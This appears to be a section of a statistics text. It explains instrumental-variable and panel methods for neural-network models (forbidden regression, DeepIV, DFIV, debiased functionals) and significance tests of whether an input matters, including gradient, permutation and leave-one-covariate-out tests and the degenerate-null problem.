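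## Instrumental variables and panel methods when the model is a network

The intervals in the previous section are valid only if the analyst has measured every confounder. With an instrument, the analyst can estimate an effect even when some confounders are hidden. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. A big conference raises demand, and the airline's pricing algorithm raises prices in response, so an analyst who doesn't know about the conference may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The cost of fuel can serve as the instrument if it affects sales only through the price. In this section, $D$ is the treatment (here the price) and $Z$ is the instrument rather than a control variable.

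### Two-stage least squares

The standard method for linear models has two steps.

1. Regress $D$ on $Z$ and compute the predicted treatment $\hat D$ for every case.
2. Regress $Y$ on $\hat D$. The slope estimates the effect of $D$.

Measured covariates enter both regressions. Suppose an extra dollar of fuel cost per seat raises the price by $0.50 and lowers sales by one ticket. Then sales fall by 1 when $\hat D$ rises by 0.5, so the slope is $-2$ tickets per dollar. The hidden conference does not bias the slope because $\hat D$ varies only with fuel costs.

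### Why two networks in a row fail

The obvious extension is to train one network to predict $D$ from $Z$ and another to predict $Y$ from $\hat D$. Suppose that the truth is

$$Y = bD^2 + e, \qquad D = Z + V$$

where $e$ and $V$ average zero at every value of $Z$, and the variance of $V$ is $1 + Z^2$. A perfect first network predicts $\hat D = Z$. But the mean of $D^2$ at a given $Z$ is $Z^2$ plus the variance of $V$, so

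$$E[Y \mid Z] = b\,(1 + 2Z^2) = b + 2b\,\hat D^2$$

Regressing $Y$ on $\hat D^2$ therefore gives $2b$, twice the true coefficient. A flexible second network learns the same wrong curve, and more data only make its estimate of that curve more precise. If the variance of $V$ were constant, the slope would be right and only the intercept would be wrong.

Econometricians call this mistake the "forbidden regression". In a mailing-list answer titled *2SLS with quadratic RHS endogenous vars*, Schaffer (2003) quotes Jeffrey Wooldridge's explanation that people assume the projection of the square equals the square of the projection. He also gives Wooldridge's remedy, which is to use $\hat D^2$ as an instrument for $D^2$ instead of as a regressor. In the example, the estimate is then the covariance of $Z^2$ with $Y$ divided by the covariance of $Z^2$ with $D^2$, which equals $b$.

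Cameron and Trivedi (2005) simulated a similar case with a true coefficient of 1 and 200 observations. Ordinary regression on $D^2$ gave 1.19. Squaring the first-stage prediction gave 1.64, with a reported interval from 1.30 to 1.98. This estimate was further from the true value than the uncorrected one. Predicting $D^2$ itself in the first stage gave 0.97. A constant variance was enough to cause the error from squaring the prediction because their regressions have no intercept.

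A first-stage network can also fail by overfitting. If it memorises the treatment of every training case, $\hat D$ equals $D$ and the second stage reduces to the original confounded regression.

### An equation for the whole function

Nonparametric instrumental variable regression replaces the linear effect by an unknown function $g$, with $Y = g(D) + e$ and $E[e \mid Z] = 0$. Averaging both sides at a given $Z$ yields

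$$E[Y \mid Z = z] = \int g(d)\, f(d \mid z)\, \mathrm{d}d$$

where $f(d \mid z)$ is the density of the treatment at that value of the instrument. The data determine the left side and $f$, and the analyst has to solve for $g$. Newey and Powell (2003), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models*, characterise identification as completeness, meaning that the only function of $D$ that averages zero at every value of $Z$ is zero itself.

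When the treatment and the instrument have finitely many values, the instrument needs at least as many values as the treatment to identify $g$. Suppose a lottery decides who can get a drug. Losers get none, half the winners take one pill and the other half take two. The losers' mean outcome gives $g(0)$, and the winners' mean outcome gives the average of $g(1)$ and $g(2)$. Even infinite data cannot separate $g(1)$ from $g(2)$, although a network would still return a number for each.

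Continuous instruments can satisfy completeness and still leave the equation ill-posed, which means that tiny changes in $E[Y \mid Z]$ can correspond to large changes in $g$. Suppose $D = Z + V$, where $V$ is standard normal and independent of $Z$. If we add a wiggle $\sin(3D)$ of height 1 to $g$, the left side of the equation changes by

$$E[\sin(3D) \mid Z] = e^{-9/2}\sin(3Z) \approx 0.011\,\sin(3Z)$$

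because averaging over $V$ blurs the peaks into the troughs. The table shows how quickly the trace fades for faster wiggles. The last column compares the data needed to measure the wiggle's height with the data needed if there were no confounding and we could regress $Y$ on the wiggle directly. It assumes that $Z$ is spread over a wide range and that we know the rest of $g$.

| Wiggle in $g$ | Height of its trace in $E[Y \mid Z]$ | Observations needed, relative to no confounding |
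|---|---|---|
| $\sin(D)$ | 0.61 | 2.7 times |
| $\sin(2D)$ | 0.14 | 55 times |
| $\sin(3D)$ | 0.011 | 8,100 times |
| $\sin(4D)$ | 0.0003 | 8.9 million times |

If the errors have standard deviation 1, estimating the height of $\sin(3D)$ with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.2 would require about 190 observations without confounding and about 1.6 million with the instrument.

Held-out data help little here, because adding the wiggle to the correct function raises the expected squared loss by only about 0.00006. Two networks that differ by a wiggle of height 1 can therefore seem equally good, and which one training returns depends on the seed or the regularisation. An interval for $g$ at a single point has to be very wide to allow for such wiggles, unless the analyst rules them out in advance. Newey and Powell do this by bounding the function's higher-order derivatives, and the width of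 the interval then depends partly on that assumption.

Weak instruments make nonlinear effects much harder to estimate precisely. Newey (2013), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation*, finds that when $D$ and $Z$ are normally distributed, the variance of the coefficient grows by a factor of $1/R^2$ with each additional polynomial term, where $R^2$ is the share of the treatment's variance that the instrument explains. In a study of schooling and earnings that used quarter of birth as the instrument, $R^2$ was 0.00133. By this formula, the quadratic term's variance would be about 750 times the linear term's, and its interval about 25 times as wide. For household spending, with income as the instrument, $R^2$ was about 0.25, so the variance only quadruples.

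Ordinary two-stage standard errors worked well in Newey's simulation, where nominal 90% intervals had coverage of 89.6% to 91.4%. But at an $R^2$ of 0.25, he raised the sample size from 100 to 500 when he added a linear term, and to 2,500 when he added a quadratic term. The true function was also constant, so leaving out higher terms could not cause bias.

### DeepIV

Hartford and colleagues' method, DeepIV, avoids the forbidden regression by predicting the whole distribution of the treatment instead of its mean. For a continuous treatment, the first network outputs the weights, means and variances of a mixture of normal distributions. The second network, $h$, then minimises

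$$\sum_i \Bigl(Y_i - \int h(d, X_i)\, \mathrm{d}\hat F(d \mid X_i, Z_i)\Bigr)^2$$

where $X$ stands for the measured covariates and $\hat F$ is the distribution from the first network. In the example with $bD^2$, the first network can learn that the spread of $D$ grows with $Z$, so the average of $D^2$ comes out as $1 + 2Z^2$ and the second network can recover $b$.

Training approximates the integral with random draws from $\hat F$. The gradient of the loss is a product of two such averages, which need independent draws. Using the same draw in both would also penalise $h$ for varying across the treatment values that are likely at a given $Z$. If the true function were $2D$, and $Z$ and $V$ had equal variances, the fitted slope with a shared draw would be 1 instead of 2.

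Analysts can tune both networks on held-out data, but Hartford and colleagues warn that the held-out losses only rank candidate models and don't measure how far $h$ is from the truth. They add that where the instrument does not move the treatment, the second stage pushes $h$ towards a constant. An analyst could easily mistake this lack of information for evidence that the treatment has no effect.

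Standard errors for $h$ are hard to get for the same reason as in the table, and Hartford and colleagues found no reasonable large-sample approximation that would give full frequentist results. Instead, they freeze both trained networks, treat the outputs of the second network's last hidden layer as treatments, and run ordinary linear instrumental variable regression on held-out data. The resulting interval is conditional on these learned features, so it does not include variation from retraining or error from features that cannot represent the true function.

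### Learned features and adversarial training

*Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) returns to two least-squares stages but uses networks to learn the features. The method, DFIV, writes $g(D)$ as a weighted sum of features $\psi(D)$. The first stage predicts these features from learned features of $Z$, and the second regresses $Y$ on the predictions and adjusts $\psi$ to improve the fit. The stages alternate because every change to $\psi$ changes what the first stage must predict. If one of the features is $D^2$, the method predicts $D^2$ itself, as in the version of Cameron and Trivedi's simulation that worked.

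Kim, Meunier and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimality and Adaptivity of Deep Neural Features for Instrumental Variable Regression* that DFIV learns at the best possible rate under certain smoothness conditions. Methods with fixed features are slower when the target function is smooth in some regions and spiky in others. The best possible rate can still be slow, since no estimator can recover information lost through the instrument. In practice, DFIV also has to invert matrices and needs large batches of data for stable training, according to *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025).

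Adversarial methods such as DeepGMM skip the first stage. One network represents $g$, and a second network is trained to find a function of $Z$ that is correlated with the residual $Y - g(D)$. Training ends when the second network can no longer find one. In the example, the second network could rule out $2bD^2$ because the residual $Y - 2bD^2$ is correlated with $Z^2$. Xu and colleagues caution that adversarial training may be less stable than two least-squares stages.

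### Intervals for a summary of the function

A single summary of $g$, such as its average slope, can have a useful interval even when $g$ itself doesn't. Bakhitov (2026), in *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators*, estimates such summaries by averaging

$$m(W, \hat g) + \hat\alpha(Z)\,\bigl(Y - \hat g(D)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the quantity to be averaged, for instance the slope of $\hat g$ at each case. This is an orthogonal score, with one change from the previous section. The weight $\alpha$ depends on the instrument, because the residual averages zero at each value of $Z$ but not at each value of $D$. For an average slope with standard normal $D$ and $Z$ that have a correlation of 0.8, the weight is $Z/0.8$. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be $10Z$, and the standard error would be eight times as large.

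The remaining bias for a linear summary depends on the error in $\hat\alpha$ times the error in $\hat g$ after averaging at each value of $Z$, so a spurious $\sin(3D)$ term in $\hat g$ counts as an error of amplitude 0.011 instead of 1. Nonlinear summaries, such as price elasticities, require the error in $\hat g$ to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ even before averaging, which may be unrealistic when the problem is severely ill-posed.

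Bakhitov tested the correction on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. With two confounded inputs and a true average slope of 1, the nominal 95% intervals performed as follows.

| Observations | Plug-in standard error | Plug-in coverage | Debiased standard error | Debiased coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.093 | 64.3% | 0.198 | 93.5% |
| 500 | 0.014 | 29.4% | 0.063 | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 16.8% | 0.041 | 95.0% |
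| 10,000 | 0.001 | 4.6% | 0.013 | 94.4% |

At 10,000 observations the plug-in estimate was off by only 0.011, but that was about ten times its reported standard error. The simulation fitted $g$ with a penalised linear method, the double lasso, so it supports the correction but doesn't show that a network would fit $g$ accurately enough.

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions*, construct valid large-sample intervals for some summaries even when many functions solve the equation. In the lottery example, $g(1)$ and $g(2)$ are unknown, but every solution gives the same value for their average minus $g(0)$. The summary has to satisfy a condition stronger than having the same value for every solution, and the value of $g$ at one chosen dose generally fails it. The paper's estimators are adversarial and can use networks.

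A confidence band around the whole curve is even harder to obtain. *Uniform inference for kernel instrumental variable regression* (2025) constructs one for a kernel method under smoothness conditions, and notes that such bands appear to be missing from the recent machine learning literature on these problems.

### Fixed effects and difference-in-differences

Panel data record the same units over time, so analysts can compare each unit with itself. Suppose unit $i$'s outcome in period $t$ is $Y_{it} = a_i + g(D_{it}) + e_{it}$, where the fixed effect $a_i$ captures everything constant about the unit, and the errors are unrelated to the unit's treatments in all periods. Subtracting the unit's mean from $Y$ removes $a_i$, whatever the shape of $g$. But the treatment term becomes $g(D_{it})$ minus the unit's average of $g$, which is not a function of the demeaned treatment when $g$ is nonlinear.

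For example, let $g(D) = D^2$. One unit's treatment rises from 1 to 3 and its outcome rises by 8; another's rises from 5 to 7 and its outcome rises by 24. After demeaning, both treatments go from $-1$ to $1$, so a network given only the demeaned treatments predicts the same change for both units. The solution is to apply the same network to the original treatment in each period and train the difference between its two outputs to match the change in $Y$.

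This works only if the unit effect is additive. If the outcome is $a_i\,g(D_{it})$, the change is $a_i$ times the change in $g$, so the unit effect remains. Taking logarithms would help if all outcomes were positive and the errors were multiplicative, but no transformation removes a unit effect that interacts with the treatment in an unknown way.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, perhaps after adjusting for covariates. A network can predict the change without treatment from the covariates while leaving this comparison the same, but it can't determine the scale on which the trends are parallel. If the untreated group goes from 10 to 12 and the treated group from 20 to 25, the effect is 3 if the treated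 group would otherwise have gained 2 points, and 1 if it would have grown by 20%.

### Labels as instruments for concepts

*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) applies instrumental variable reasoning to explanations. The paper starts from concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts, such as "has a green back", from an image and then predict the label from those concepts. The context of a photo can affect both the image and the human annotations used for training. In one photo of a cormorant, coloured reflections apparently led the annotator to mark the bird's back and upper tail as definitely green.

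Their remedy uses the label, here the bird's species, as an instrument. They replace each annotation $c$ with its average for the species, $E[c \mid y]$, and train a network to predict these averages from images. If the hidden context is independent of species, it adds the same constant to every average. For the cormorant's back, the species average was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the debiased model predicted 0.11.

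On a dataset of 11,788 photos of 200 kinds of birds, with 312 annotated concepts, the method raised the share of test images with the correct species among the top five predictions from 39.5% to 49.3%. The average rank correlation between the concepts predicted from images and those predicted from species rose from 0.406 to 0.508. Both measures tend to be higher when the concepts carry information about the species, and the method builds this information into the training targets. The gains are therefore little evidence about whether the label is a valid instrument.

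Exclusion would require the species to affect the image only through the listed concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman's model violates this because it includes a direct path from the label, here the species, to the image, in case the list is incomplete. Suppose one unit of a concept changes an image feature by 1, and the species variable raises the concept one for one but also changes the feature directly by 0.5. Regressing the feature on the concept's average for each species then gives 1.5 rather than 1. Bahadori and Heckerman deliberately route as much predictive information as possible through the concepts, which may suit a classifier but attributes the direct effect of the species to the concepts as well.

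Independence is doubtful too. If photographers usually find cormorants near water, and reflections add 0.3 to the average "green back" score for cormorants but nothing for crows, the 0.3 remains in the species average. Averaging also erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females, so a debiased concept can misdescribe the bird in the picture. Bahadori and Heckerman's synthetic experiment, where they know the true concepts, draws the confounder independently of the label and generates the features without a direct path, so it can't expose failures of independence or exclusion.

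## Testing whether an input matters to the outcome

The standard output of a linear regression includes a t-test for each input, which rejects the hypothesis of a zero coefficient if the estimate is more than about two standard errors from zero. A network has no such coefficient, so the analyst must first define what it means for an input not to matter. The hypotheses below all concern the population regression function $f_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. A single trained network doesn't require a test, because the analyst can change the input and see whether the output changes. It nearly always does, since training rarely removes an input's effect completely.

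### Three null hypotheses

Let $X_j$ be the input in question and $X_{-j}$ all the others. There are three common ways to say that $X_j$ doesn't matter:

- **Slope null:** the derivative $\partial f_0 / \partial x_j$ is zero everywhere.
- **Mean null:** $E[Y \mid X] = E[Y \mid X_{-j}]$, so $X_j$ adds nothing to the expected outcome once we know the other inputs.
- **Prediction null:** the best possible prediction without $X_j$ has the same expected loss as the best possible prediction with it.

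With squared loss, the mean null and the prediction null coincide. Leaving out $X_j$ raises the smallest achievable loss by

$$\psi_j = E\bigl[(E[Y \mid X] - E[Y \mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr]$$

which is zero only if the two conditional means agree. They can differ under other losses. Suppose an input raises a patient's risk of complications from 10% to 20%. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no complications" either way, so leaving out the input costs no accuracy even though it doubles the risk.

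Conditional independence is a stronger hypothesis, under which $X_j$ gives no further information about $Y$ once $X_{-j}$ is known. An input that changes only the spread of the outcome satisfies the mean null but violates conditional independence. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, prove that conditional independence implies the prediction null for any loss, so evidence against the prediction null is also evidence against conditional independence. They also prove that the two hypotheses are equivalent for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification networks.

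The slope null and the mean null are equivalent if $f_0$ is differentiable and every combination of inputs within some box can occur. Without the second condition, the slope null can hold when the mean null is false. Suppose $X_j$ always lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the mean outcome is 0 throughout the lower range and 1 throughout the upper. Then $f_0$ has zero slope at every value that occurs, but the mean outcome still depends on $X_j$. None of the three hypotheses is causal, because all of them can be false for an input that has no effect on the outcome but shares a hidden cause with it.

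### A test based on the gradient

Horel and Giesecke test the slope null with the average squared derivative,

$$\lambda_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_0(X)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If $f_0$ is linear, $\lambda_j$ is the squared coefficient, so the hypothesis is the same as in the t-test. Replacing $f_0$ with a trained network and averaging over the data gives an estimate of $\lambda_j$. This needs only one network and its gradients.

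The estimate is never negative, so estimation error pushes it above zero even when the true value is zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, we can't use the usual linear approximation, because the derivative of a square is zero at zero. Horel and Giesecke use a second-order approximation, which gives

$$r_n^2\, \hat\lambda_j \;\to\; E\left[\left(\frac{\partial h^*(X)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right], \qquad r_n = \left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2(2d+1)}}$$

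where $d$ is the number of inputs and $h^*$ is a random function, the large-sample limit of the network's rescaled error. With eight inputs and 100,000 observations, $r_n$ is about 11, whereas the corresponding factor for a regression coefficient, $\sqrt n$, is 316.

In some cases this limit is $B^2$ times a ratio of two weighted sums of chi-square variables, where $B$ is an upper bound on the size of $f_0$ and its derivatives, up to the sixth order when there are eight inputs. Nobody knows $B$ in practice. The test rejects too often if the analyst sets $B$ too low and loses power if $B$ is too high. Horel and Giesecke suggest adding several columns of pure noise to the data and choosing $B$ from the largest statistic among them, so the critical value depends partly on how the network happens to respond to a few noise columns.

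The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, a bounded sigmoid activation and bounded weights. The proof needs a limit on the variety of functions the network can represent, and the bounds Horel and Giesecke had for deeper networks were too loose. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) proposes significance tests for networks with several layers. The network multiplies the inputs by a learned matrix before the first layer, and a penalty during training can shrink an irrelevant input's column to zero. The theory relies on finding exactly the relevant inputs with probability approaching one, which requires every relevant input to have an effect above some threshold. It also describes the exact minimiser of the penalised loss, which training may not reach.

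### Eight variables with a known answer

Horel and Giesecke tried their test on simulated data with eight independent inputs, each uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the outcome

$$Y = 8 + X_1^2 + X_2X_3 + \cos(X_4) + e^{X_5X_6} + 0.1X_7 + \text{noise}$$

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and $X_8$ had no influence. They trained a network with 25 hidden units on 100,000 observations.

We can check its statistics by hand. The slope in $X_1$ is $2X_1$, and the mean of $X_1^2$ is $1/3$, so the average squared slope is $4/3$. The slope in $X_2$ is $X_3$, whose mean square is $1/3$. The last column of the table gives the share of 250 simulated datasets in which a t-test from a linear regression rejected at the 5% level. The table omits $X_3$ and $X_6$ because they play the same roles as $X_2$ and $X_5$.

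| Input | True average squared slope | Network's estimate | Estimated loss from leaving it out | t-test rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.333 | 1.31 | 0.089 | 7% |
| $X_2$ | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.112 | 7% |
| $X_4$ | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.021 | 5% |
| $X_5$ | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0.130 | 10% |
| $X_7$ | 0.010 | 0.0101 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| $X_8$ | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 | 4% |

The t-test reliably finds only $X_7$, the weakest of the seven relevant inputs, because the best straight line is flat in all the others.

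The two measures of importance rank the inputs differently. Leaving out $X_1$ increases the mean squared prediction error by the variance of $X_1^2$, which is $4/45$ (about 0.089), while leaving out $X_2$ increases it by $1/9$ (about 0.111). So $X_1$ is four times as important as $X_2$ by squared slope but less important by the increase in prediction error.

The network test detected all seven relevant inputs in every dataset. Its error rate for $X_8$ depended on how Horel and Giesecke approximated the limiting distribution. With the chi-square series, cut off after a few terms, the test wrongly found $X_8$ significant in 35% of the datasets. With a second approximation, which uses 500 networks with random weights to imitate $h^*$, it never did. A test with a true error rate of 5% would have only about a 3 in a million chance of no rejections in 250 datasets, so the second critical value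 was too high, although Horel and Giesecke call the result perfect. The test still detected every relevant input because there was so little noise that even the statistic for $X_7$ was about 2,400 times as large as the one for $X_8$. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often the test would find a weak effect.

Horel and Giesecke repeated the experiment with correlated inputs, and the rate of wrong rejections stayed at 0.4%. However, the irrelevant input, $X_8$, remained independent of the others, so the experiment did not test the harder case, in which an irrelevant input is correlated with a relevant one.

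They also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 inputs and the logarithm of the price as the outcome. The inputs with the largest statistics were the last sale price (1.64), land area (1.62) and month of sale (1.34). House area came tenth, with 0.057. Of the 68 inputs, 64 were significant at the 5% level, and the other four all measured changes in median prices.

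With this many sales, even a very weak association can be significant. Some of the slopes may also not be identified. The inputs include a property's total assessed value, its land value and its building value. If the total is the sum of the other two, as is usual in property assessment, no one can change just one of the three. The network still gives each of them a significant score.

### Retraining on shuffled data

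Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, simulate the null hypothesis instead of using the limiting distribution. They compute the average squared derivative for a trained network. Then they shuffle the values of $X_j$ among the cases, train a new network and recompute the statistic, repeating these steps 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics that exceed the original one. The method works for any architecture with computable derivatives, and it accounts for the randomness of training because every shuffled statistic comes from a newly trained network. However, the test requires 500 extra training runs per input, which is impractical for a large network.

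A second test checks whether an association is nonlinear. Its null hypothesis is that the derivative is constant, and it generates artificial outcomes from an additive model in which $X_j$ enters linearly. In simulations with 500 observations, it rejected the null hypothesis for 5% of truly linear effects, all quadratic and cubic effects, and 86% of sine-shaped effects.

Shuffling a column also destroys its correlation with the other inputs. Mandel and Barnett measured the consequences with eight inputs, one of them irrelevant. At a nominal level of 5%, the test wrongly found this input significant 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 9% when their average absolute correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. The likely reason is that, in a network trained on the original data, the irrelevant input can pick up part of a correlated input's effect. Shuffling removes the correlation,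 so the statistics from the shuffled data are smaller and the original one looks unusually large. Mandel and Barnett therefore recommend the test only for nearly independent inputs, a condition that few observational datasets meet.

They applied the test to data from 2,890 people, of whom 1,760 had Parkinson's disease. The inputs were age, sex and summaries of five genes. The test detected two of the three genes that earlier studies had linked to the disease (p < 0.001 and p = 0.010) and neither of the two comparison genes. Linear regression led to the same conclusions, so these data don't show an advantage of using a network.

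### Leave-one-out importance

The prediction null suggests a more direct test, which is to train one model with the input and one without it and compare their losses on new data. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of an input, or of a group of inputs, as

$$\psi_j = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-j})$$

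where $V$ measures how well a function predicts in the population, $f_0$ is the best function of all the inputs and $f_{0,-j}$ is the best function that ignores $X_j$. In this general definition, $f_0$ need not be the regression function. $V$ can be $R^2$, classification accuracy or the AUC, among others. With squared loss, many authors call this measure LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out".

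The estimand $\psi_j$ depends only on how well the best possible models could perform, not on any particular network. A trained network may ignore a useful input because it relies on a correlated one instead.

The estimate needs no debiasing because $f_0$ maximizes $V$, so a small error in the fitted function lowers $V$ only in proportion to the square of the error. With cross-fitting and errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, Williamson and colleagues obtain the usual normal confidence interval from the influence function, provided that $\psi_j > 0$. Their method also lets the analyst test whether $\psi_j$ exceeds a chosen threshold, which is often more useful than testing against zero when the dataset is as large as the house sales dataset.

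Dai and colleagues developed a similar test for deep networks and images. They replace a group of inputs, such as the pixels in one region of a lung scan, with a constant and train a second network on the masked images. Both networks have errors of their own, which would dominate the comparison if a very large test set made the standard error small enough. The test set therefore has to be small relative to the training set. For example, if the excess loss shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$, where $n$ is the number of training cases, the test set must grow more slowly than $n^{0.8}$, which is about 1,600 for 10,000 training cases.

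The result also depends on how the data happened to be split. Dai and colleagues repeat the split a few times and combine the p-values. If five splits give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, one of their rules multiplies the median, 0.03, by 5/3 to get a combined p-value of 0.05.

### The degenerate null

The normal interval for $\psi_j$ fails when the true importance is zero, which is the null hypothesis of a significance test. If $X_j$ is irrelevant, the best models with and without it are the same function and have the same loss on every case. The influence function is then zero, a case called the degenerate null. The estimate and its standard error both shrink towards zero faster than usual, so their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

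Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, use an example with no inputs to show that an estimated difference in loss can vary much less when the true difference is zero. They test whether the mean $\mu$ of $Y$ is zero by comparing a model that predicts the training mean with one that predicts 0. The true difference in squared loss is $\mu^2$. With 500 training cases, 500 test cases and a standard deviation of 1 for $Y$, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 if $\mu$ is 1, but only 0.005 if $\mu$ is 0.

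In this example, when $\mu$ is 0, the estimate divided by its standard error behaves like $Z_1 - |Z_2|/2$ in large samples, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. A one-sided test at the 5% level then rejects about 2.4% of the time, and more data don't change this. With a network, the distribution of the ratio depends on the errors of the two fits and is unknown.

The error can go in either direction. Chen and colleagues tested two irrelevant inputs at a nominal error rate of 5% in 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 observations each. They used least squares when there were 5 inputs and the lasso when there were 1,000.

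| How the test evaluates the two models | 5 inputs, continuous outcome | 1,000 inputs, continuous outcome | 5 inputs, binary outcome | 1,000 inputs, binary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same cases | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| On separate cases (Williamson and colleagues) | 5.1% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| On separate cases (Dai and colleagues) | 4.6% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| On partly overlapping cases (Zipper) | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
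| On the same cases, with added noise (Dai and colleagues) | 10.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% | 38.6% |

### Remedies and what they cost

Evaluating the two models on separate cases restores the normal distribution, because each model's average loss has ordinary sampling error even when the true difference is zero. But it loses the main advantage of a paired comparison, which is that the random part of each case's outcome affects both models' losses and largely cancels in their difference.

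To see how much this matters, suppose an input explains 1% of the outcome variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. The remaining noise is normal with variance 1, so $\psi_j = 0.01$, and we know both functions exactly and evaluate them on 10,000 cases. The table shows the chance that a one-sided 5% test detects the input.

| Test | Standard error under the test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
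| Same cases, no correction (wrong error rate) | 0.002 | over 99% |
| Separate halves | 0.028 | 10% |
| Zipper with 90% overlap | 0.007 | 45% |
| Same cases, widened by $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.002, plus a margin of 0.01 | 5% |

With separate halves, we would need about 500,000 observations for an 80% chance of detection.

Chen and colleagues' method, Zipper, lets the two evaluation samples share some cases. When the input is irrelevant, the shared cases contribute nothing to the difference, so the normal approximation depends on the cases that aren't shared. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping at least 50 unshared cases in each sample and capping the overlap at 90%. In their simulations, this kept the error rate close to 5% and detected weak effects more often than separate samples did. The simulations used linear methods, but Chen and colleagues also applied Zipper to handwritten digits with deep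 networks.

One can also keep the paired comparison and add artificial noise to each loss difference, as Dai and colleagues do in one version of their test. The noise prevents the variance from vanishing, but the analyst has to choose how much to add. Chen and colleagues followed Dai and colleagues' suggestions and still got error rates of up to 38.6%.

Widening the interval is simpler. Verdinelli and Wasserman add a margin on the order of the outcome's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, which is far larger than the estimate's error under the null. In the example, the margin is as large as the effect, so the test almost never detects it.

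Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, derive a smaller margin from a different comparison. They train only one model for the outcome, with all the inputs. In each test case, they replace the value of $X_j$ with a random draw from its distribution given the other inputs, and measure how much the loss rises. A simple way to draw this value is to predict $X_j$ from the other inputs and add the prediction error of a randomly chosen case. With squared loss and accurate models, the average rise in loss is $2\psi_j$, so they divide it by two.

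For an irrelevant input, this measure goes to zero if either the outcome model learns to ignore the input or the draws come from the right distribution. In a linear model with normal inputs, the bias for an irrelevant input shrinks as $1/n^2$, compared with $1/n$ for leave-one-out importance. This allows a margin that shrinks much faster than $1/\sqrt n$. However, the rate comes from the linear case, and on a breast cancer dataset a margin proportional to $1/n$ was still so wide that the test found nothing.

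Their alternative is a paired nonparametric test. For each test case, it compares the loss with the real value of $X_j$ to the loss with the drawn value. If $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given the other inputs and the draws come from the correct distribution, each loss is equally likely to be the larger one. A sign test, which counts the cases where the real value gives the lower loss, then has the correct error rate at any sample size. It needs no standard error, so the degenerate null is not a problem. In the example above, it would detect the input over 99% of the time. On the breast cancer data, the related Wilcoxon test found relevant inputs and rarely rejected the null hypothesis for an artificial irrelevant one.

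All of this depends on the quality of the draws. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of the draws. Because the p-value uses every test case, this distance covers all the draws together, and it can be large even when each draw is nearly right. If the draws are normal and their mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations, the distance is 0.02 for one case but 0.57 for 1,000 cases. The actual error rate may be much lower than this bound.

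The evidence on separate samples is mixed. Chen and colleagues found error rates close to 5%, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that, in simulations with 100 correlated inputs, the separate-sample test had little power and needed a large sample even to control its error rate.

### Two copies of an input

Suppose again that the outcome is $2X_1$ plus noise and that $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, with a variance of 1. Leaving out either input does not increase the squared loss, because the other contains the same information, so each has zero importance. Leaving out both raises the loss by 4. Someone who tested each input separately and dropped everything insignificant would discard the only useful information in the data. Testing the two as a group avoids this, and the methods of Williamson and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues both allow it.

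The other tests give different results when one column is a copy of another. A network trained by gradient descent from small random weights splits the effect about evenly between the two columns, so the squared gradient is about 1 for each. When Mandel and Barnett shuffle a column, it becomes useless and its gradient falls to nearly zero. Their test therefore rejects for both columns, although each satisfies the mean null. In the conditional test of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the second column predicts the first perfectly, so the drawn value equals the real one and no loss changes. They exclude this case by assuming that no input is a function of the others, since otherwise there is no unique set of relevant inputs.

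Near copies cause a milder version of the problem. If an input has variance 1, a linear effect with coefficient $b$, and a correlation of $\rho$ with one other input, its leave-one-out importance is $b^2(1-\rho^2)$. With a coefficient of 2, the importance falls from 4 to 0.08 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.99.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) propose a measure in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* that removes this dependence. It evaluates $f_0$ as if $X_j$ were independent of the other inputs, with each keeping its own distribution:

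$$\psi_j^{\text{dec}} = \iint \bigl(f_0(x_j, x_{-j}) - \bar f(x_{-j})\bigr)^2\, p(x_j)\, p(x_{-j})\, \mathrm{d}x_j\, \mathrm{d}x_{-j}$$

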